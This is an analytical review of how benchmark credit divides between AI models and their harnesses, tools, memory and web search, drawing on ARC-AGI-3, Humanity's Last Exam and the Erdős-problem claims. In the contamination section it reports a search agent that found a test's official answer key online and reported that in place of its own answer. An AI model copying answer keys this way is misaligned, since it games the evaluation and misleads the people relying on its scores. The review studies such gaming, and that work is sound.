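Lewontin's argument explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable ability, which can't differ much from one another. The models in the Harbor study were up to 45 points apart, so the choice of model could explain much more of the variation in results. The harness figure from Zhang and colleagues rests on one model in two harnesses, one of which came from the company that made the model.

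The two papers also measure different quantities. Both percentages in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are small because whether a system solves a particular task depends mostly on the task and on luck. The ratio between them, nine to one in favour of the model, is more informative. The figures in *Coding Agents Have Converged* come from results that teams chose to submit, so a harness may look good because the team using it worked harder. Repeat submissions of the same model in the same harness also typically differed by 5.4 points.

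A balanced experiment avoids some of these problems by running every model in every harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five models whose weights are public, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each, or 8,025 runs in all. They divided each average score into five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between runs

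The analysis splits the variation into a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction, which arises when a harness suits some models better than others. This is essentially the equation that Lewontin criticised, with the model in place of the genes and the harness in place of the environment. The harness effect and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Given Lewontin's objection, that share describes only these 25 combinations of model and harness, and it could differ in a study with better models or worse harnesses.

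Wang and colleagues also found that the differences between harnesses usually came more from how often the system gave an answer than from how good its answers were on the questions answered under every harness. For example, if a harness stops a run too early, the model gets no credit for work it had nearly finished.

### Gains that belong to the combination

The effect of the interaction between model and tool can't be credited to either one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had it write a full plan before using any tools, and a third had it take turns as planner, worker and reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher in one harness than in another, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6. The effect of changing the harness therefore depended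 on the model, and the 28-point figure for Claude Opus 4.7 would be badly wrong for GPT-5.5.

The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, as they do in the study's main analysis, the difference is 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may be due to that tool rather than to how the harness organised the work. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

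A harness can also matter without changing the total score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that harnesses often change which tasks a system solves. For instance, a system might solve 60 out of 100 tasks with each of two harnesses, but only 45 of the same tasks with both. The averages would show no harness effect, although the choice of harness could matter a great deal to a user with one particular task.

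The harness can also affect how many tokens a model uses, and therefore its cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to a fortyfold difference in tokens, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points. These differences make the results of Gundlach and colleagues less surprising, since they took cost into account.

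Companies may make credit even harder to divide by training a model inside their own harness. Gundlach and colleagues observed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code and suggested that Anthropic may have adapted each to the other, although their data can't confirm it. Ronacher suspected the same cause when newer Claude models invented fields in another harness's editing requests. If this suspicion is right, the model's weights contain some knowledge of the harness, and switching to another harness removes the benefit of that knowledge as well as the original software.

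### One exam, four scores

The position paper *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies the objection to leaderboards. Its leading example is Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of difficult questions that specialists in many academic fields wrote to test AI systems. GPT-5.5 scores 41.4 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2, but the paper says leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5". The paper attributes the 15.8-point gap to the composition of the system, not to a better model.

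The two systems do have the same network. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel while it answers. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the 57.2 also includes tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives all four scores, which lets a reader separate them:

| | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
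|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% | 14.1 |
| Gain from Pro | 1.7 | 5.0 | |

Tools account for most of the gap. They add 10.8 points with ordinary computing effort and 14.1 with the Pro setting, for a Shapley average of about 12.5. The extra computing adds 1.7 points without tools and 5.0 with them, for an average of about 3.3. It may help more with tools because the model has search results to work through, but the scores alone don't show the reason.

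These shares also divide only the 15.8-point difference between the two systems, leaving undivided the network's own contribution, the 41.4 per cent that GPT-5.5 scored with neither addition. Dividing the difference is usually enough for deciding what to add to a model.

The ICML paper's pilot audit of 26 leaderboard entries on 11 tests found widespread failures to disclose what the systems consisted of. The paper proposes classifying systems into four levels by how complex the process of producing an answer is, and it draws on the theory of distributed cognition, the tradition of Hutchins's work on the ship's crew. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, a reporting protocol that accounts for how much computing power each system used, which would make the Pro setting visible. In the GPT-5.5 example, though, the larger part of the gain came from tools, so the report would also need to list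 the tools.

### How developers label their results

OpenAI's April 2026 table for GPT-5.5 had separate rows for Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools, and included its competitors in both:

| Model | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
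| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% |

When the models have tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from second place to last, and GPT-5.4 Pro rises from fourth to first. A company that published only one column could choose the one in which its model looked better. But these changes in rank don't prove that OpenAI's models are better at using tools, because "with tools" doesn't specify which search engine, harness or computing budget each system had.

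In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported only with-tools scores for Humanity's Last Exam: 57.2 per cent for Astra, 65.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 63.6 for Claude Opus 5. The scores are labelled honestly and are useful to customers who will have search and code anyway, but they don't allow even the simplest ablation, a comparison of scores with and without tools. Astra's score equals that of GPT-5.5 Pro, and a reader can't tell whether Astra's network would score higher without tools and gain less from them, or the reverse. On the same page, OpenAI marked a test of locating items on a screen "no tools" and disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness for the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

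Researchers who publish tests are sometimes no clearer than the companies. Results for the same model on the same test often disagreed, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, audited well-known papers for details such as the harness, the model's settings and the cost. In many cases, the papers did not disclose enough to explain the disagreement.

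*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes more detailed labels. Its Model, Scaffold and World framework separates what comes from the network, what comes from the software around it, and what comes from the environment, including the knowledge available there. An accompanying template covers four kinds of information, called identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applied both to public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and found that the reports left out information needed to tell the model's contribution from the help it received.

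Such problems show why it helps to consider the environment separately. Suppose mathematicians split an open problem into ten smaller claims, and a system proves each one with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The network may have found every proof, and Lean may have rejected hundreds of bad attempts, but the decisive idea may have been how the mathematicians split the problem. The framework lets a report describe each contribution without assigning it a percentage.

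Zhang and colleagues would accept either of two designs for tests that compare models. Testers can put every model in the same disclosed harness, which gives a clear ranking that may hold only for that harness, or they can vary both model and harness and report how often the ranking changes. Gundlach and colleagues would choose the harness by purpose. Testers who want to predict ordinary performance would use the harness people will have in practice, and those who want to estimate the most a system can do would take the best result from several harnesses. Taking the best result suits safety assessors, provided they don't credit the model alone with it.

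## Whether assisted success carries over to new tasks

Access to a `solve_hanoi` function doesn't help a model with other puzzles, but access to a Python interpreter might let it solve puzzles its developers never considered. Only testing on new tasks can show how general the whole system is, and whether that generality comes from the model, the tool or the people who built the harness.

In 2026 this question became a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing AI. The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. The foundation wants to measure how far AI is from general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

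### Games without instructions

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Nobody explains the goal, the rules or what the keys do. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of these games, FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and on later levels one click can change several tiles.

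The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to keep the games distinct. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test companies' models and reserves the rest for a competition.

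The score depends on how many moves a player needs on first meeting a game. For each completed level it is

level score = (human moves / AI system's moves)²

where the human figure is close to the median for people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many moves as that scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so a system that clears only the first three of six levels can get at most 6/21 of the marks, or 29 per cent. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves. A system with a code interpreter could therefore try out thousands of moves in a simulation without lowering its score.

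The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every game, and OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### A harness that worked on one game and not another

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its official leaderboard excluded special harnesses. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5 per cent. The foundation argued that a harness could bring in the intelligence of the people who designed it. A designer who has seen the public games can build in their solutions. To prove this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves. A designer who knows only what kind of game to expect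 can still add suitable strategies, or choose tools that help only with such games.

The foundation also had evidence from an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python to search and reorganise the record of its moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness.

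*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this contrast. The first, that the models could read the grid well enough, seems sound, since the same model nearly mastered TR87 once it had the right support. The second is that success with an engineered harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The example supports this less well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three target games, and the researchers reportedly had no access to the rest. If so, the 97.1 per cent was itself success on a new game, and the contrast shows that the harness did carry over to new games, but unevenly.

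The Duke team supplied a way to store and search past moves, but the model wrote the Python that searched them and chose what to do next, so it would also be inaccurate to say that people solved the game for the model.

### Retained reasoning and Chollet's distinction

By July, the best official scores were 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed much of Sol's poor result to how the official harness managed its memory.

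Sol writes private reasoning before each move. The harness discarded that reasoning afterwards, so on the next turn Sol could see only its earlier moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

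In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any developer using a company's models can switch on. Companies offer different settings, which may make comparisons less fair, but he considered this acceptable if reports state the settings and costs clearly.

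The article's headline comparison is unfair because Sol's 38.3 per cent comes from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2 per cent comes from the private games, which are harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the private ones.

Chollet's criterion depends on what people made an aid for and who can use it, not on whether the aid is inside the network, which matters to many sceptics of machine understanding, or whether the model relies on it constantly, as Otto relies on his notebook. `solve_hanoi` is therefore an illegitimate aid in a test of Tower of Hanoi, and a general-purpose Python interpreter is a legitimate one. The criterion is more permissive than the foundation's own tests, which still provide no interpreter.

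The distinction is useful because an aid that nobody designed for the test can't contain the test's answers. It is harder to apply when outsiders don't know how an aid was developed. The classification of a technique may also change over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as software that outside researchers built around a model, and that companies later developed it into products such as OpenAI's o1. It predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will be built into products in the same way.

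A rule about harnesses also can't stop a company from training the network for a benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, some of Opus 5's apparent generality came from training on similar puzzles, even though its official ARC-AGI-3 score involved no special harness.

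### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on private games in two harnesses, and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra meant preserving its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. Astra's scores and total costs varied with its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

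| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, $ thousands | Adapter cost, $ thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are Astra's best in each harness, but they come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 98.6 per cent in the other. All the differences ARC Prize describes between the two harnesses concern memory. Neither harness gave Astra a code interpreter or web search, so the gap doesn't show what those tools add.

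Sources differ on some of the figures. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6 per cent and the live version 99.99. The first figure matches the adapter run at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best run, although 99.99 is slightly above the 99.9 in the foundation's table. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66 per cent in a post, but the table gives 62.7. The foundation's table is the better record, and Lehmann and Vahdati still found 99.9 on the official leaderboard in mid-November. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7.

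It is debatable whether preserved reasoning is an aid at all. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody would call that outside help. If they forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes to go by, a low score might reflect their memory more than their intelligence. The model also wrote the preserved text itself, and OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

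On the other hand, a stored copy of a model's reasoning is more exact than human memory and resembles a scratch pad, which ARC Prize's human testers did not have. Deciding what to write down could also be part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model has to make that decision. It now reports both scores, one to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the other to show how a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it.

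Whether memory counts as an aid matters less for the question of carry-over. The adapter's features contain no strategy for the games and don't produce high scores by themselves. With the same two kinds of memory support, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games. The adapter therefore let Astra use an ability that Sol largely lacked, and most of the generality in the 99.9 per cent score came from the model. That ability may still be narrower than general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

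### Programs that Astra wrote during play

The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, from the researchers who built the Duke harness. It let Astra run its own code in a sealed-off environment. For each game, Astra wrote its own tools, including programs that read the board, predicted the effects of moves and searched for a plan. In TU93, a maze with guards and patrols, it began with `maze_solver.py`, then added combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and moving patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

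ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That difference is a reason not to compare the runs directly with human scores, but it doesn't show that the ideas came from the interpreter.

Each of Astra's programs was nearly as specialised as `solve_hanoi`, and `patrol_solver.py` would be no use in a game about coloured tiles. But Astra's ability to work out which program a game needed, and to write it, carried over from game to game. That ability did not come from the interpreter. PRO-LONG supplied a place to run code and a searchable record of past moves, neither of which solves a particular game. The TU93 example is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games than the private scores, because TU93 is public and Astra may have seen it in training.

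### Which part of the memory mattered

OpenAI had changed two memory settings at once. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, changed the parts of the harness separately, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He compared four versions:

| Version | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
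| Summaries and notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries only | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86 per cent of the gap between the Standard and Adapter versions, provided the model was still invited to take notes. So a harness can provide most of the benefit on these games without access to a model's private reasoning. The invitation is a single sentence asking the model to include in its reply any information to carry forward. Like the request for a summary, it gives no information about the games, and the model has to choose what to keep.

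The exact shares are uncertain because each average includes only one run per game. Two runs of the Standard version on FT09, for example, scored 58.2 and 18.1. An earlier run of the summaries-only version on FT09 scored 71.4 before ending in an error, and Lencevicius replaced it with one that scored 18.1. Counting the earlier run would reduce the share of the gap due to replayed reasoning from 57 to 35 per cent. He also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to help a lot. Even among these, no version scored above 14.3 on R11L, so better memory was not enough on every game.

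A model can fail a task because it has lost information it needs. In a separate experiment, Lencevicius gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, 200 short tasks that depended on a fact from much earlier. The model succeeded in all 200 when it had the full history, and also when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When the fact had been dropped and the model couldn't look it up, it succeeded in 15, about what guessing among the ten options would achieve. Something similar happens in ARC-AGI-3 when a model forgets a rule it has discovered, because discovering the rule again uses up moves.

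### Models that build their own harness

If people have to design a new harness for each new kind of task, the system's generality comes partly from them. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tested whether models could design harnesses themselves. Each model wrote a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, used it to play five public games, read the results and revised its code, then did the same again. The researchers tested every version on 20 other public games whose results the model never saw. They ran this process 27 times with seven models, two of which they tested at two levels of reasoning effort. No person edited the code or gave advice between stages.

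The first versions scored from 0 to 97.1 per cent on the 20 other games, with an average of 24.5. Two revisions raised scores by 8.4 points on the five games the models had learned from but by only 2.8 on the others. The 95 per cent interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the true gain could be zero. The effect of revision varied widely. One of Sol's harnesses rose from 20.4 to 53.6 per cent over its two revisions, while another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 as it became much cheaper to run.

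Part of the problem was choosing which version to keep. The models were free to leave a harness unchanged but never did. Keeping whichever version had scored best on the five practice games raised the average gain on the other games to 4.5 points. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 per cent on the 20 games with its final harnesses. It wrote the harnesses and played the games itself, so these scores can't be due to a human engineer's strategy for ARC-AGI-3, except for anything Astra had learned about the games in training. The researchers had also given it a general programming harness and documentation for the games. But Astra did at least as well on the foundation's private games with an ordinary memory harness, so there is little sign that building a special one helped.

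Swapping harnesses between models better separates the harness's contribution from the player's. Harnesses that Sol had built did not improve the play of two weaker OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, so those models' own play limited their scores. Even Sol scored close to zero in harnesses that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, so there the harness was the limit. Neither a good harness nor a good player could make up for a serious weakness in the other.

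People still built better harnesses for some models. At the same effort setting, Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on every public game in Tycho, a harness that people had helped to develop, but averaged 40.0 in the final harnesses it built for itself. This gap doesn't measure the value of human guidance alone, because Tycho also keeps a complete record of play and seems to call the model far more often. Tycho's developers also used the whole public set when choosing among strategies, so its perfect score is weak evidence of success on new games. The same caution applies to TNW's statement that an Nvidia harness took Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, because the first result comes from private games and the second from public ones.

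### Improving a harness for one task or for many

A harness doesn't have to work on other tasks if the model can revise it for each one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared this approach with using one shared harness. They first had models improve a shared harness on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and used ten more to choose the best version. On 34 new tasks, the three models' average success rate was 63.2 per cent with both the original harness and the improved one.

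On ARC-AGI-3, models could revise their harness separately for each public game while playing it. Compared with repeated attempts in a fixed harness, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2 per cent. When the models could revise only their stored memories, and not their tools and skills, they scored 59.3 and 25.9 per cent respectively. These figures aren't comparable with scores for a first attempt, because the models had up to 2,000 moves per game and kept their best result.

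Results on the two games from the Duke example were much the same as before. With all revisions allowed, both models scored 100 per cent on TR87 but less than 9 per cent on BP35. This suggests that BP35 was much harder for these models, which would also explain the Duke result without assuming that the harness contained a strategy specific to TR87.

Revising a harness for each game can be a general method even if none of the finished harnesses is general. People gave the model a starting harness and a way to change it, and the model made the changes. But the games provide the time and frequent feedback that this method needs on a new task, and many other tasks don't.

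### Notes, programs and trained weights

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested what remains useful when both old and new tasks arrive over time. It used the first ARC test, in which each puzzle has a hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. A system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules and could keep notes and programs between puzzles. It incurred a penalty for each example it requested and each wrong answer. The researchers then tested it on new puzzles with the same 25 rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it had not seen. For comparison, they ran a copy of the system whose memory they erased before every puzzle.

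Without expert instructions, the harness tested most in the study usually gained little from its stored notes. With expert instructions to write, check and save a program for each rule, GLM-5.3 Flash cut its penalties by 74 per cent on familiar rules. On new rules the reduction was 7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Its programs were correct but, like `solve_hanoi`, each solved only the problem it was written for.

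The researchers also trained the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM's replies in the same harness. This reduced its penalties by 57 per cent on familiar rules and 29 per cent on new ones. Before training, Qwen solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles without the harness but only 18 with it, so part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

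In this experiment, changes to the network carried over to new rules, but stored programs did not. The trained model got some of that ability from copying the replies of GLM, which had worked from expert instructions that the trained model never saw. The comparison also used small models and the easiest of the three ARC tests. Astra's programs for ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a stronger model may not need its old programs to carry over if it can write a suitable new one each time.

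## Whether finding an answer counts as solving the problem

A code interpreter runs only the code the model gives it, so a correct result is some evidence that the model chose the right calculation. But a web search can return a finished answer to a system that could not have worked it out. Two systems with search may therefore get the same score even if one worked out the answers and the other only looked them up.

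### One puzzle, three searches

Suppose a user asks for the fewest moves that solve Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and four pegs instead of three. The answer is 49. A model with Python could write a program that searches all 1,048,576 arrangements of the disks. A model with web search could get to 49 in three ways:

- Copying: the model finds a page that lists answers for several numbers of disks, and reports the one for ten.
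- Reasoning over sources: the model finds only a method. Move the k smallest disks to a spare peg using all four pegs, move the rest to the goal using the other three, then move the k disks on top. If F(n) is the number of moves for n disks, F(10) is the smallest value of 2 × F(k) + 2^(10 − k) − 1. The model works through the smaller stacks and finds that k = 6 is best, giving 2 × 17 + 15 = 49.
- Research: the model wants to know whether anything shorter exists. It discovers that the puzzle writer Henry Dudeney published the same problem in 1907, with cheeses on stools, and follows later references to a proof from 2014, in French, that the method can't be beaten with four pegs.

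All three replies get the same mark, but they support different predictions. Dudeney gave answers for 8, 10 and 21 cheeses. If the user then asked about 11, a model that could only copy from his book would have no answer to copy, while the model that used the method would answer 65.

### The ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he gave it to ChatGPT, which identified a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search the web for solutions to every problem the site marked as open,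 and it found ten.

Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references. On his site, as The Decoder explains, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found solutions only in the sense of locating existing ones, so it was false to call the problems "previously unsolved".

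Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, concluded that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Sawhney and Sellke's own account, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), makes the searches sound harder than that:

- Problem 1043: the solution was a side comment between two theorems in a paper from 1961, and even a published review of the paper had missed it. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.
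- Problem 515: the solution followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.
- Problem 750, on which GPT-5 found partial progress: the problem asks for a certain kind of infinite network in which any m points include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no links among them, where ε is a small fixed number. GPT-5 found a paper with a slightly different result, that any m points include (1 − ε)m which split into two groups with no links inside either. It then pointed out that the larger group must contain at least half of those points, which is enough.

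Sellke was working for OpenAI, but anyone can look up the references. The easiest cases can fairly be called copying, but Problem 515 took research and Problem 750 took a little reasoning about a source. None of the ten solutions was new, since other mathematicians had already proved the results.

Finding existing solutions was still useful. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on another Erdős problem before discovering that somebody had solved it. Terence Tao regards literature searches as one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that it is "a mistake to say it's 'just a search engine'".

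### Checking that a solution is new

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, repeated the mistake two months later before getting it right. They gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, and on Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333 that was, to their knowledge, the first a language model had found fully autonomously. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

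Erdős Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, had a solution by 4 January 2026. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, turned the argument into a formal proof that the program Lean could verify. This established that the proof was correct but not that it was new, since a correct proof of Problem 333 would have passed the same check. To check for novelty, a forum participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that such a search can never rule out an earlier solution.

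Tao accepted the result as new but noted that people had located similar results with similar proofs. He explained that the literature contained no solution because Erdős had misstated the problem and mathematicians had worked out what he meant only a few months earlier, so hardly anyone could have tried it.

Novelty is easier to establish when a problem is famous. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for decades and most believed it, so they would almost certainly have known about an existing disproof. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and one of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation.

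Counts of AI successes often mix new solutions with existing ones that were found. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 successes, of which five were apparently new solutions and eight were old ones that the team located, while Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. On either count, most of the 13 were existing solutions, so 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proving things.

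A test can also prevent copying from the start by using unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August. The models had no internet connection. They could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, dated up to 2022, for methods and earlier results, but there was no known complete solution to copy. Each model had one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture, and had to produce a proof that Lean would accept. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

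One of Astra's two was Problem 74, about networks much like those in Problem 750. Suppose we colour the points of a network so that linked points never share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the parts are close enough to needing two, three colours suffice for the whole network. It disproved the conjecture in all six of its attempts, using what looked like three different arguments, which would be surprising if it were reciting a single text.

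Such a test becomes less useful as its problems are solved, because future models may find the solutions online or have them in their training data. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the test, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October.

### Test answers on the open web

Most benchmarks use questions with known answers, and their designers usually publish both. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, examines what happens when a system with web search finds the answer key. The researchers ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

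This happened on about 3.4 per cent of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1 per cent in SimpleQA and between 1.9 and 4.2 per cent in GPQA. In one case an agent worked out a wrong answer, found the official one and reported that instead. On Humanity's Last Exam the agents did better on contaminated questions than on others, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the team blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 per cent.

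Even if the drop was 15 percentage points, it would change the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point (0.15 × 3.4). However, Han and colleagues note that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were only 2.2 points apart on that test.

Their count is a minimum, because they looked only for certain addresses on one site. When they switched search off, the most thorough agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to about a third. When they allowed only pages from before the test's release, scores fell less but were still lower than with full search, so later pages, including copies and discussions of the questions, had probably helped. GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions, so the agents seem to have needed little from the web for that test.

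Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at what the pages contained. They used another model to judge whether a page that the agent had opened contained direct evidence for the answer to the test question. Their main results are for Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on medical questions. The last column combines their counts of questions with a leaked answer:

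| Test | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2% |

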